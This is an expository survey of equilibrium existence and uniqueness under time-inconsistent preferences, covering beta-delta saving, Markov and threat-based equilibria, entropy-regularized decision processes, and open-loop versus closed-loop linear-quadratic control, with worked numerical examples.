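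The theorems concern different kinds of equilibrium. Peleg and Yaari studied Nash equilibria between selves. Goldman (1980), in *Consistent Plans*, gave sufficient conditions for a subgame-perfect (Strotz–Pollak) equilibrium. Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, argued against subgame perfection as the standard solution when tastes change. They preferred recursive optimisation, the method economists use for most other dynamic problems, and proved that a recursively optimal strategy exists in a class of finite problems with random events.

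Economists often want a plan simpler than a strategy that depends on the whole past, so they look for a Markov-consistent plan, in which past decisions matter only through the current state, such as remaining wealth. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, note that such plans do not generally exist. They prove that over a finite horizon, even a small amount of smooth uncertainty in production ensures that one does.

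The project example shows how uncertainty can help. Suppose self 2 inherits x plus a random amount drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. An exact tie now has probability zero, so it no longer matters how self 2 would settle it. The probability that self 2 completes the project rises smoothly from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6, so self 1's expected payoff no longer jumps. Self 1's best choice is x = 0.6, which yields 1.4.

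### Replacing jumps with a cost of self-control

Even when an equilibrium exists, a small change in the options can change the payoffs a lot. In the original project example, suppose self 1 can do at most m units of work. If m is 0.49, self 1 cannot persuade self 2 to complete the project, so self 1 does nothing and gets 0. If m is 0.5, self 1 gets 1.5. Gul and Pesendorfer regard such jumps as a serious drawback of Peleg and Yaari's solution, because economists usually model choices as continuous so that they can apply calculus.

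They propose an approximation in which the person can resist temptation at a cost. The value of a decision problem is the highest value, over all plans, of

U(path) − Σ [V(t)* − V(t)].

Here U is the person's initial ranking of consumption paths, V(t) measures how tempting the chosen option is in period t, and V(t)* is the value of V for the most tempting option available. The sum is the total utility lost to self-control over all periods. This value is continuous if U and the V functions are, so it does not jump when the options change slightly.

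Theorem 6 first assumes that consumption can take only a finite set of levels. For any sophisticated person's ranking of decision problems on that set, some self-control model gives exactly the same ranking and also covers the continuous case. The proof multiplies all the temptation functions by a large number α. On a finite set, there is a smallest difference in temptation between two unequally tempting options and a largest gain in U. If α is large enough, resisting even the smallest temptation lowers utility by more than any such gain raises it, so the person always gives in. When two options are equally tempting, choosing between them takes no self-control, so the person chooses the one with higher U, as in Strotz's rule.

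In the project example, let U be self 1's payoff, and let temptation be self 2's payoff multiplied by 100. If m is 0.49, completing the project means resisting a temptation of size 1, so the best plan is worth 2 − 0.49 − 1 = 0.51. The best plan is worth about 1 if m is 0.495, and 1.5 if m is 0.5. Its value rises steeply but no longer jumps. If work comes only in steps of 0.1, the self-control model gives the same choices as the game between selves, because completing the project after 0.4 units of work would mean resisting a temptation of size 10 to gain only 2.

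Therefore, no finite set of observed choices can distinguish the two models. The theorem replaces the selves with one person who has a single ranking and loses utility by resisting temptation, but it does not give the original game the equilibrium it lacked. Economists disagree about whether the single person is the better description.

### When the equilibrium is unique

In *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973) proved an existence and uniqueness theorem for what they call sophisticated solutions, the plans that Pollak's backward procedure produces. They also showed that naive planning is consistent only if the future is functionally separable from the present, which roughly means that present consumption does not affect how a person ranks future options.

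Selden and Wei, citing Blackorby and colleagues, note that a sophisticated person may have several best plans even when each self's utility is smooth, rises with consumption, and is strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two equally good plans is better than either. Under the same conditions, a naive person with a fixed budget has only one best plan.

With three periods, an equilibrium exists. Self 3 consumes whatever is left, and strict quasi-concavity gives self 2 a single best division of any amount it inherits. Self 2's response changes continuously with that amount, so self 1's payoff is also continuous and has a maximum. But self 2's response may be curved, and self 1's payoff may then have two equally high peaks. If there is an earlier self, a small change in what it leaves can make self 1 switch from one peak to the other. A lack of uniqueness at one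 stage can therefore cause a jump in the payoff of the self before, even in a problem that wasn't designed to produce one.

Gabrieli and Ghosal (2009), in *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example in which self 2 does not divide its wealth in anything close to fixed proportions. Self 1 passes on units of an asset that pays one unit of consumption per period, and self 2 can trade the asset for consumption at a price of 0.2. If self 2 inherits one unit, it consumes 1 and keeps the whole unit for self 3. If it inherits two, it consumes about 2.24 and keeps only 0.79. A self 1 that cares much more about period 3 than about period 2 therefore does not want to pass on more wealth, even if doing so would not reduce its own consumption. In their economy, no asset price then makes self 1 hold exactly the one unit that exists, so there is no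 competitive equilibrium, although the selves still have an equilibrium at many given prices.

Uniqueness is much easier to obtain if later selves always divide their wealth in fixed proportions. The paths that result as self 1 varies its own consumption then lie on a straight line. Two of them can't tie for best, because strict quasi-concavity would make a path between them better than both.

A person with beta–delta preferences who divides a stock over any finite number of periods has only one subgame-perfect path of consumption if utility is logarithmic or takes the power form that Groneck and colleagues use. The last self consumes everything. Given that, the self before it has a single best choice, which is to consume a fixed share of whatever it inherits, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self back to the first period. With logarithmic utility, β = 1/2, δ = 1 and four periods,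 the shares are 2/5, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so a stock of 10 units is consumed in amounts of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

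## Saving over an infinite horizon and the problem of many equilibria

Backward induction starts from the last self, but an infinite horizon has no last self. Every self has to predict what its successors will do, and they have to predict their own successors, so no choice can be worked out independently of later ones. Economists use infinite horizons to model nations and dynasties, and also people who never know which period will be their last.

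Economists usually look for a single rule that each self would want to follow if all later selves followed it. Many saving problems have such a rule, and some have several. Selves can also sustain other behavior by letting their choices depend on the past.

### A rule that is the best reply to itself

Suppose a self with wealth w consumes c and its successor inherits R(w − c), where R is the gross return on saving (1.05 for 5 percent). A stationary Markov rule h sets consumption at h(w), whatever the date and however earlier selves arrived at w. If all later selves follow h, their consumption is worth

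V(w) = u(h(w)) + δ · V(R(w − h(w))).

The factor β does not appear here, because the current self applies it only once, to the future as a whole. That self chooses c to maximise

u(c) + βδ · V(R(w − c)).

The rule c = h(w) is a stationary Markov equilibrium if following it is a best choice for each self, at every level of wealth, when all later selves follow it too. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time Consistent Policies and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe it as a fixed point, because the best reply to the rule is the rule itself. It remains an equilibrium if selves may also react to history, since a self gains nothing by doing so when its successors respond only to wealth.

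Logarithmic utility gives an exact solution. Suppose later selves always consume some share k of their wealth. One percent more wealth next period then means one percent more consumption at every later date, which adds 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) times as much to V as it adds to log consumption in one period. So V(w) equals ln(w)/(1 − δ) plus a constant, and the current self maximises

ln c + [βδ/(1 − δ)] · ln(w − c),

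plus terms that do not depend on c. At the best choice, 1/c equals [βδ/(1 − δ)]/(w − c), which gives

c = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ) · w.

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, each self consumes about 7.0 percent of wealth, compared with 5 percent when β = 1. This share does not depend on the return R. It also does not depend on k, so a self would still consume 7.0 percent if it expected its successors to save much more or much less.

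Long finite horizons lead to the same answer. With 10 periods left, counting the current one, the equilibrium share is 16.9 percent. It falls to 7.6 percent with 50 periods left and to 7.03 percent with 100.

With other utility functions, the share of wealth that is best for a self to consume does depend on what it expects its successors to consume. An example is the power form from the comparison of naive and sophisticated savers, with θ = 2 and a return that exactly offsets long-run impatience (R = 1/δ). A self would consume 5.9 percent of wealth if it expected its successors to consume 5 percent, but only 4.7 percent if it expected them to consume 8 percent, because it would save more to protect later selves from poverty. The only constant share that a self would choose when it expects its successors to choose the same share is about 5.8 percent.

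This game goes back to Phelps and Pollak's 1968 paper, in which the players are successive generations of a nation and β measures how much less a generation cares about its descendants than about itself.

### Threats of further lapses

Every self in the logarithmic example would like all selves, itself included, to save more. If everyone consumes the share k, wealth t periods ahead is proportional to (1 − k) to the power t, and the current self's value is

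[1 + βδ/(1 − δ)] · ln k + [βδ/(1 − δ)²] · ln(1 − k),

plus terms that do not depend on k. This is highest at k = 5.1 percent. At a given level of wealth, moving everyone from 7.0 to 5.1 percent is worth as much to a self as 6 percent more consumption at every date. But a self that expects the others to consume 5.1 percent would still rather consume 7.0 itself.

Selves that can observe the past can avoid this. Suppose each self consumes 5.1 percent as long as all its predecessors did so, and after any lapse every self consumes 7.0 percent forever. A self tempted to lapse then compares 5.1 percent for everyone with 7.0 percent for everyone, and prefers 5.1. The threat is credible because consuming 7.0 percent is a best reply when later selves will do the same, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same threat can sustain any constant share between about 3.6 and 7.0 percent, so the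 equilibrium conditions alone no longer determine how much the person saves.

People reason this way when they refuse a single cigarette because they think it would lead to many more. In 2015 Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin used history-dependent equilibria to argue that poverty can undermine self-control. People with few assets and limited credit may be unable to use such threats to keep themselves saving, while richer people with the same preferences accumulate wealth indefinitely.

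Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull considered a person who faces the same decision in every period, with past choices having no effect on later options. They proved that the equilibrium is unique if utility has a lower bound and patience does not decline with delay, a condition that beta–delta discounting meets. Under beta–delta discounting, a threatened loss also hurts the selves who must carry it out, so they must be threatened with a loss larger by a factor of at least 1/δ. The next threat must be larger again, and eventually the required loss exceeds what is possible. This argument does not apply to the saving example, because saving changes later wealth and logarithmic utility has no lower bound.

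The threat in the saving example may also not be credible. After a lapse, the next self is supposed to accept 7.0 percent forever, although it would be better off if everyone ignored the lapse and went back to 5.1 percent. If a self expects its successor to go back, the threat won't deter it from lapsing.

Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a stricter requirement in 1996. An equilibrium is reconsideration-proof if it gives the self whose turn it is the same value after every history, and no other equilibrium with this property gives a higher value. No self then wishes to restart the plan from an earlier point.

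Under logarithmic utility, extra wealth adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so one can ignore wealth and apply the test to the plans themselves. The plan that reverts to 7.0 percent fails because a self is worse off after a lapse. A milder response passes, in which the self after a lapse consumes 6.03 percent, the next 5.80, the one after that 5.67, and so on back towards 5.1. The self that consumes 6.03 percent gains as much from its own extra consumption as it loses from that of its successors. The self that lapsed only loses from this later extra consumption, by just enough to offset what it gained from the lapse.

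No plan with equal values after every history can do better in this example. To give every self a higher value, each would have to consume a smaller share than the one before, and the shares would fall towards zero so fast that the plan could never deliver that value. Kocherlakota's criterion therefore selects 5.1 percent rather than the 7.0 percent of the stationary Markov rule.

### Several Markov rules for one problem

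Many economists rule out threats by considering only Markov rules, but this does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, even in a very small problem. Suppose a person chooses each evening between an early night, which leaves them rested the next day, and a late night, which leaves them tired. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and let the payoffs be as follows.

| | Early night | Late night |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10 | 15 |
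| Tired | 0 | 2 |

One equilibrium is to choose an early night every time. A late night would give a rested self 5 more today but 10 less tomorrow. It weights tomorrow's loss at 0.54, so the loss counts as 5.4 and outweighs the gain.

Another equilibrium is to stay out late whenever rested and go to bed early whenever tired. Being rested tomorrow is less valuable under this rule, because the next self will stay out late. Being rested only moves the cycle forward by a day, which is worth 15 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …), or about 7.9. The current self values that at 4.3, less than the 5 it gains by staying out late. The value to a rested self is 64 under the first rule and about 53 under the second, and a tired self also prefers the first. With β = 1, only the first would be an equilibrium.

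Both equilibria survive small changes in the payoffs. For example, both exist if a late night when rested is worth anything from 14 to 15.4. Vieille and Weibull proved in 2009 that this kind of multiplicity does not require exact payoff values, and that non-exponential discounting can produce an "addictive" equilibrium alongside a "virtuous" one.

Saving problems can have infinitely many Markov rules. Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, study a consumer with beta–delta preferences who divides output f(k) between consumption and next period's capital. They choose a long-run level of capital and build a saving rule that approaches it through increasing levels s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Any self that inherits at least sₙ but less than sₙ₊₁ leaves exactly sₙ₊₁.

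A self that starts at sₙ has no reason to leave slightly more than sₙ₊₁, because its successor would consume all of the extra and the return is too low to make that attractive. If it leaves slightly less, its successor falls below the step and leaves only sₙ₊₁ instead of sₙ₊₂. Krusell and Smith space the steps so that the successor is indifferent between those two amounts. The current self strictly prefers the larger amount, because it discounts between the next two periods by δ, while its successor discounts between them by βδ. It therefore leaves no less than sₙ₊₁.

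This works for any resting level at which the gross return on capital lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the net return can be anywhere between about 7.5 and 50 percent per period. A continuum of rules leads to each such resting level. As β approaches 1, the interval shrinks to a point, because the construction works only if successive selves disagree.

The rules can lead to very different paths of wealth. Suppose the return is constant at 20 percent and utility is logarithmic. Under the rule of consuming 7.0 percent of wealth, wealth grows by about 12 percent per period forever. Under a step rule, with the same preferences, wealth closes about 29 percent of the remaining gap to the resting level each period and then stays at that level.

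Krusell and Smith prove that each step rule is an equilibrium on an interval of capital around its resting level. Their proof does not settle whether such resting levels still exist when selves can choose from the full range of wealth. In 2018 Dan Cao and Iván Werning gave conditions under which they do not. In their model, either every Markov equilibrium has the person save at all levels of wealth, or every one has them run wealth down. Which case holds depends on whether the interest rate exceeds a threshold set by β and δ alone. There may still be more than one equilibrium, but wealth moves in the same direction in all of them.

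One can also select among rules by keeping only those that are limits of finite-horizon equilibria. In the logarithmic example, this leaves the 7.0 percent rule. This method has the advantage of not relying on an infinite horizon, but it excludes the better outcomes that threats could sustain.

### Why a floor under wealth makes saving jump

Jumps in the saving rule, like those in step rules, can be unavoidable. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2015), in *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, consider a person with a steady income and power or logarithmic utility who can borrow only up to a limit. The interest rate exactly offsets long-run impatience. The borrowing limit keeps net wealth, defined as the present value of income minus debt, above a positive floor. Chatterjee and Eyigungor prove that no Markov equilibrium of this model has a continuous saving rule.

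Logarithmic utility with β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and a floor of 100 shows why. Without the floor, the person would consume 7.0 percent of net wealth and run it down by about 2 percent a period, approaching zero without reaching it. With the floor, a self whose wealth is 102.1 or less leaves its successor exactly 100. If the rule were continuous, a self with slightly more than 102.1 would leave its successor between 100 and 102.1, and the successor would then run wealth down to the floor. A self with 107.2 would leave exactly 102.1.

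That last choice cannot be optimal. If the self leaves a little more than 102.1, its successor will pass on about 42 cents of each extra dollar, which the current self values because it thinks its successors save too little. Below 102.1 the successor passes on nothing, so the reward for saving jumps at that point, and a self with 107.2 strictly prefers to leave more. Assuming a continuous rule therefore leads to a contradiction.

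When the rule has jumps, the person may stop dissaving while wealth is still well above the floor. A self whose wealth is just on the upper side of a jump may hold on to it because if that self spent even a little, the next self would spend a great deal.

This result solved the puzzle of why computed rules had many jumps, even when the programmer started from a known smooth solution. Economists often solve such models on a computer by allowing wealth to take only a finite list of values. Chatterjee and Eyigungor point out that the lowest value on the list acts as a floor, so the computer was correctly solving a slightly different model that has no continuous solution.

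Chatterjee and Eyigungor restore continuity by allowing lotteries over next period's wealth. At a jump, a self is indifferent between consuming little and leaving a lot, and consuming more and leaving less. Because utility is concave, it does better to consume the average of the two amounts for certain and let a fair lottery decide which level of wealth its successor gets. They prove that, with lotteries available, an equilibrium exists in which consumption and average saving rise continuously with wealth. The model also implies that a present-biased person may want to gamble with savings.

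Random income can have a similar effect without any lottery. In 2001 Christopher Harris and David Laibson showed that the consumption rule is continuous if income in each period comes from a distribution with a continuous density and β is close enough to 1. Chatterjee and Eyigungor likewise computed practically the same rule with and without lotteries when income is volatile enough or present bias is small.

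### When a Markov rule exists and is unique

An equilibrium can exist without being continuous. In *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) prove that a stationary Markov equilibrium exists for beta–delta savers even when production involves no uncertainty. They assume that utility is continuous, increasing and strictly concave, and that output rises continuously with investment. Saving in their equilibrium never falls as wealth rises, but it may jump. A self that is indifferent between saving levels chooses the higher one, which earlier selves prefer. The same tie-breaking rule helped in short finite games.

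Existence is harder to prove for other forms of discounting. Beta–delta selves disagree only about how much the present counts relative to everything later. But if the weight on utility t periods ahead is 1/(1 + t), selves disagree about every pair of future dates, and a single way of settling ties may not suit all earlier selves. For general discount weights, Balbus and colleagues prove existence when next period's wealth is random enough that no single value has positive probability. They note that some examples without such uncertainty have no equilibrium of this kind.

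Uniqueness requires stronger assumptions, which Balbus and colleagues give in their survey of beta–delta saving. They start from the fact that the current self and its predecessor value the same consumption differently. Let W be the value to the current self, which discounts the future by an extra factor of β, and V the value to its predecessor, which does not place that extra discount between these dates. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

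V(w) = (1/β) · W(w) − [(1 − β)/β] · u(h(w)).

With β = 1, the formula reduces to V = W, the starting point of ordinary dynamic programming. With β below 1, it can be used to find an equilibrium. One starts with any guess for V, works out what the current self would do and how it would value the result, and uses the formula to get a new V. If the new V equals the guess, it belongs to an equilibrium.

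The method works well if a higher V always leads to a higher new V, and if the expected value of investment rises smoothly at a diminishing rate. Balbus and colleagues ensure both by assuming that utility is zero at zero consumption and that investment affects the probability of success. For example, investing more may make a good harvest more likely, but there is always some chance that the stock falls to zero and stays there. A small cut in saving then makes success only slightly less likely, so it can no longer cause an abrupt drop in the next self's saving, as it does under Krusell and Smith's rules.

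Under these assumptions there is exactly one stationary Markov equilibrium, and the method finds it from any starting guess. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by δ, so with δ = 0.95 it takes about 45 rounds to make the error ten times smaller. The assumptions exclude saving at a known interest rate and logarithmic utility, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The result therefore doesn't resolve the problem of multiple equilibria in the most familiar models.

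### Randomised rules and entropy

A self that may choose at random among equally good actions has another way to settle ties. This helps with existence, because even a problem with finitely many states may have no equilibrium in which every self picks one definite action. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, models in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Rewards may depend on the date and state from which a self judges them, so the result covers many sources of time inconsistency besides discounting. The main assumptions are:

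- The state takes countably many values, and each self chooses from a closed and bounded set of actions with no infinitely thin parts.
- Rewards may be unbounded, but their growth across states is limited, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the process tends to return from extreme states.
- Rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the action.

The proof first gives each self a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions. Each self then has exactly one best reply, in which the probability density of an action is proportional to exp(H/λ), where H is the value of that action. Better actions are more likely, but none is ruled out. Because this reply changes continuously with what the self expects of its successors, a fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium for every positive λ.

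Cao and Wang then let λ shrink to zero. Probability concentrates on the best actions, and some sequence of the regularized equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original problem, which has no entropy bonus. Both problems therefore have an equilibrium, but in the original one the selves may have to randomise. The theorem does not directly cover someone who can save any amount at a known interest rate, because wealth could then take uncountably many values and would change without randomness.

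Finding the equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, computes the best reply to a guess about the future, calculates the value if all selves adopted that reply, and repeats. Each round improves the policy under exponential discounting, but need not do so under time inconsistency. Cao and Wang prove that the algorithm converges to a unique regularized equilibrium, at an exponential rate, if discounting is strong enough relative to λ. They also assume that discount weights are a weighted average of exponential ones and that actions can change payoffs only by a limited amount. Beta–delta weights have the required form, with weight β on the discount factor δ and weight 1 − β on a discount factor of zero.

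A two-state example shows what can go wrong when discounting is weak. A person in a bad state chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of leaving that state permanently. Each period in the bad state costs 2 + 4a, and λ is 0.01. The discount weight on a cost t periods ahead is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which is close to beta–delta discounting with β = 1/2.

If later selves will make almost no effort, being trapped next period is worth about −51, so the current self tries as hard as it can. But if all selves try that hard, being trapped next period is worth only about −3. The disutility of effort exceeds that loss, so the current self leaves the escape to its successor. Policy iteration therefore alternates between these two answers forever, even though the regularized problem has exactly one equilibrium, in which each self makes an average effort of about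 0.49 and being trapped next period is worth about −4.

When the algorithm converges, its policies are also approximate equilibria of the original problem. One part of the remaining gain from deviating shrinks as λ gets smaller, and another shrinks with each round of the algorithm. But a smaller λ makes the second part shrink more slowly, and if λ is too small given the strength of discounting, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

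## What open-loop and closed-loop policies may depend on

In the saving problems above, each self takes into account that leaving more wealth will lead its successor to consume more. Control theorists also study equilibria in which later selves carry out fixed actions, whatever the present self does. The outcome can depend on which of these assumptions a self makes about its successors, even if preferences stay the same.

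### How each equilibrium treats a deviation

He and Zhou describe a closed-loop strategy as a function from the past path of the state to an action. An open-loop control specifies an action for each date in each scenario, where a scenario is a sequence of outside random events. For example, an open-loop plan for paying off a debt can make June's payment depend on the exchange rate, but not on how much the person paid in May.

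Li, Ni and Zhang (2018), in *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, define both equilibria in discrete time. Self k wants to keep a cost Jₖ low. This cost depends on the state that self k inherits and on all actions from date k onwards. Let ū(0), …, ū(N) be a list of actions, and let x̄(k) be the state to which they lead at date k. The list is an open-loop equilibrium if, for every date k and every alternative action v,

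Jₖ(x̄(k); ū(k), ū(k+1), …, ū(N)) ≤ Jₖ(x̄(k); v, ū(k+1), …, ū(N)).

The later actions are the same on both sides. A closed-loop equilibrium is a rule Φ, from dates and states to actions, that meets the earlier condition for an intrapersonal equilibrium, with costs in place of values. For every k, every x and every v,

Jₖ(x; Φ(k, x), then Φ) ≤ Jₖ(x; v, then Φ).

Here "then Φ" means that later selves apply the rule to whatever state they find, so if v leads to a different state, it usually changes their actions too. Li and colleagues study linear rules, in which the action is a fixed matrix times the state. *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments* (2025) draws the same distinction for continuous time, where an open-loop deviation alters the control process and a closed-loop deviation alters the feedback mapping.

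The two conditions also cover different states. An open-loop equilibrium is defined for one starting state, and each self considers only the state the plan leads to. If no self deviates, the rest of the plan remains an equilibrium at every later date. A closed-loop equilibrium must hold from every state at every date, including states the selves never reach.

Li and colleagues show that an open-loop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each self picks an action and takes all the other actions as given. It is still a Nash equilibrium if selves may respond to the past, as long as the planned actions are always possible, because a later self can adopt the strategy of taking the same action whatever happened before. But it is usually not subgame perfect, because after a deviation the next self would face a different state and generally want to do something else.

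### Two selves and a debt

Suppose a person owes 1 unit and has two chances to reduce the debt. Self 0 adds u₀ to the debt and self 1 adds u₁, so a repayment is a negative number. The debt is x₁ = 1 + u₀ after the first step and x₂ = 1 + u₀ + u₁ after the second. Self 0 minimises u₀² + 3u₁² + x₂², and self 1 minimises u₁² + x₂². Self 0 therefore weights self 1's effort, u₁², three times as heavily as self 1 does.

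If self 0 could commit, it would set both derivatives of its cost to zero. This requires u₀ = −x₂ and 3u₁ = −x₂, so u₀ = −3/7 and u₁ = −1/7. But self 1 would then inherit a debt of 4/7 and prefer to repay half of it, 2/7, instead of the planned 1/7, so self 0's plan is time-inconsistent.

To find the closed-loop equilibrium, start with self 1. It minimises u₁² + (x₁ + u₁)², so it chooses u₁ = −x₁/2 whatever debt it inherits. Self 0 puts this rule into its own cost, which becomes

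u₀² + 3(x₁/2)² + (x₁/2)² = u₀² + (1 + u₀)².

The minimum is at u₀ = −1/2, and self 1 then chooses −1/4.

In the open-loop equilibrium, self 0 treats u₁ as a fixed number. The term 3u₁² is then a constant, and self 0 minimises u₀² + (1 + u₀ + u₁)², which gives u₀ = −(1 + u₁)/2. Self 1 still chooses u₁ = −(1 + u₀)/2. Both conditions hold only at u₀ = u₁ = −1/3.

| | u₀ | u₁ | Final debt | Cost to self 0 | Cost to self 1 |
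|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed plan | −3/7 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 (0.43) | 0.20 |
| Closed-loop equilibrium | −1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 (0.50) | 0.13 |
| Naive planning | −3/7 | −2/7 | 2/7 | 25/49 (0.51) | 0.16 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 (0.56) | 0.22 |

Self 1 repays half of what it inherits except under the committed plan. Given this, self 0 does best by repaying 1/2, its closed-loop choice. In the open-loop equilibrium, self 0 repays less because it assumes that self 1 would repay 1/3 even after inheriting a smaller debt. In fact, a self 1 that inherited 1/2 would repay only 1/4.

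With two selves, if self 1 always has a single best action, self 0 does at least as well in a closed-loop equilibrium as in an open-loop one. Self 1 takes its best action in both, and in the closed-loop equilibrium self 0 chooses the path it likes most among all those on which self 1 takes its best action.

The open-loop and closed-loop equilibria still differ when outside chance affects the debt. Suppose a random charge or refund of 0.2, each equally likely, changes the debt between the two steps. In the open-loop equilibrium, self 0 still repays 1/3, and self 1 repays 0.43 after a charge and 0.23 after a refund. Self 1 responds to the random event but would not respond to a change in self 0's payment. Someone who watched only equilibrium play would see self 1 repay half of its debt every time, as in the closed-loop equilibrium.

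### Why the weight on later effort drops out

The weight self 0 puts on u₁², here 3, does not affect the open-loop equilibrium. Self 0 holds u₁ fixed when it compares its own actions, so the term 3u₁² cancels. In the closed-loop equilibrium, a self 0 with weight w repays (w + 1)/(w + 5) of the debt. If w is 100, it repays 96 percent to spare its successor, at a cost to itself of 0.96. In the open-loop equilibrium it still repays only a third, at a cost of about 11.3.

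If w is 1, the committed plan and both equilibria coincide, with each self repaying 1/3, because self 1 does what self 0 would want. Self 0's cost is then at a minimum with respect to u₁, so a small change in self 1's repayment barely affects it, and self 0 can ignore self 1's response without making a mistake. If w is 3, self 0 thinks that self 1 repays too much. A smaller debt would reduce self 1's repayment, which gives self 0 an extra reason to repay.

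The same cancellation occurs with any number of selves. Li and colleagues point out that whether an open-loop equilibrium exists can depend on a self's weights on the states and on its own control, but not on its weights on later controls.

An example at the start of their paper uses more ordinary preferences. Four selves steer a randomly disturbed state towards zero. Each self gives a control cost s periods ahead a weight of 1/(1 + s), and the squared final state, when it is s periods ahead, a weight of 2/(1 + s). Self 0 would like self 1 to cancel 60 percent of the state, but self 1 would cancel only 50 percent if it could commit its successors.

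In this example, the equilibrium formulas of Li and colleagues imply that self 0 cancels 57 percent of the state in the open-loop equilibrium and 53 percent in the closed-loop one. This order is the reverse of the debt example's because self 0 now thinks its successors do too little. A larger state would make them do more, so self 0 is more willing to leave them a larger state.

### When each equilibrium exists

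The debt example is a linear-quadratic problem: the state changes linearly with the controls, and the costs are quadratic. For such problems, Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if and only if some plan meets two conditions at every date:

- The stationarity condition requires that a small change in a self's own control leave its cost unchanged to a first approximation.
- The convexity condition requires that the cost curve upwards, or at least not downwards, as the control moves away from its planned value.

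Because the costs are quadratic, these conditions rule out large deviations as well as small ones. They apply to both kinds of equilibrium, but in the open-loop case one holds later controls fixed when calculating the effect of a change. In the debt example, self 0's stationarity condition is u₀ + x₂ = 0 in the open-loop equilibrium and u₀ + x₁ = 0 in the closed-loop one.

If the state evolves the same way whichever self is judging, the conditions become Riccati equations. Solving them backwards from the last date shows how strongly each self responds to the state. The matrices in the closed-loop equations are symmetric and describe each self's future costs from any state. The open-loop matrices are generally not symmetric and describe only the effect of a small change in the state when later controls stay fixed.

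Li and colleagues show that there is exactly one linear closed-loop equilibrium if no self puts a negative weight on any state and every self puts positive weights on its own and all later controls. When the problem is solved backwards from the last self, each self faces a strictly convex cost and so has a single best action in every state.

They have no comparable guarantee for open-loop equilibria, and write that one is hard to obtain even when all the weights have the usual signs. To see why, let the state consist of two numbers, x and y, which start at 1 and 0. Self 0's control, u₀, changes only x, while self 1's control, u₁, changes x and y by the same amount. Self 0 minimises u₀² + u₁² + (x + 3y)², and self 1 minimises u₁² + x², with x and y taken at their final values.

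If each self takes the other's control as given, self 0's optimality condition is u₀ = −2u₁ − 1/2 and self 1's is u₀ = −2u₁ − 1. These lines are parallel, so no open-loop equilibrium exists from this starting point. The closed-loop equilibrium does exist, with self 0 choosing −5/9 and self 1 choosing −2/9.

The opposite can happen if some weights are negative. In the debt example, suppose self 0 enjoys watching self 1 make an effort, so w = −9. The open-loop equilibrium is still (−1/3, −1/3). But if self 1 responds to the debt, self 0's cost becomes u₀² − 2x₁². Self 0 can lower this cost without limit by running up more debt, so there is no closed-loop equilibrium.

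Li and colleagues give a larger numerical example of this kind, with three dates, two state variables and two controls at each date. An open-loop equilibrium exists, but a linear closed-loop one does not, because self 1 can reduce its cost without limit by moving its controls in one direction. They then change only the selves' weights on later controls. This leaves the open-loop equilibrium unchanged, but a closed-loop equilibrium now exists. The two equilibria have the same rule at the last date, when no later self can respond, but very different rules at the first date. For example, the first-date response of the second control to the first state variable is 0.66 in the closed-loop equilibrium and 0.002 in the open-loop one.

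*Weak Closed-loop Solvability for Discrete-time Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (Sun, Wu and Li, 2025) shows that in time-consistent problems, an open-loop optimum exists whenever a closed-loop one does, but not the reverse. When selves have different preferences, however, either kind of equilibrium can exist without the other.

### Writing an open-loop plan as a rule

One can describe an open-loop equilibrium by a rule that produces the same path. In the debt example, the rule is that self 0 repays a third of what it owes and self 1 repays half. This rule looks like a closed-loop policy, but it is not a closed-loop equilibrium, because self 0 would repay 1/2 if it expected self 1 to repay half of any debt.

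Li and colleagues make the same point about their general result. If an open-loop equilibrium exists from every starting point, each self's action in it is a fixed matrix times the state. But these matrices do not in general form a closed-loop equilibrium, because they are calculated on the assumption that later selves do not respond to a deviation. *Equilibrium controls in time inconsistent stochastic linear quadratic problems* (2018) explains that in ordinary control, an open-loop optimum written as a rule coincides with the closed-loop optimum under suitable conditions, but that this relation no longer holds under time inconsistency.

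Ji (2025), in *On the equilibrium strategy of linear-quadratic time-inconsistent control problems*, gives the exact condition for the relation to hold in a continuous-time model without random events, where a deviation lasts for a vanishingly short interval. Under Ji's assumptions, there is a unique closed-loop equilibrium, and its path is also an open-loop equilibrium if and only if a term, Ω, is zero at almost every date. This term measures how much the later selves' response to a deviation would change the present self's cost. In the debt example, the corresponding effect is zero when w = 1. Ji remarks that the condition fails in almost all cases, but supports this with an example and does not prove it.

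Ji also shows that an open-loop equilibrium exists if and only if a two-point boundary value problem has a solution. Such a problem specifies the state at the start and its marginal cost at the end, and a solution is a path that fits both. *Open-loop equilibrium strategy of time-inconsistent deterministic linear-quadratic problems* (Ji, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to costs that also include linear terms and products of state and control. Both papers link the boundary value problem to a Riccati equation. The 2026 paper describes the open-loop equations as generally unsolvable because they lack symmetry, so it has to show case by case that a solution exists.

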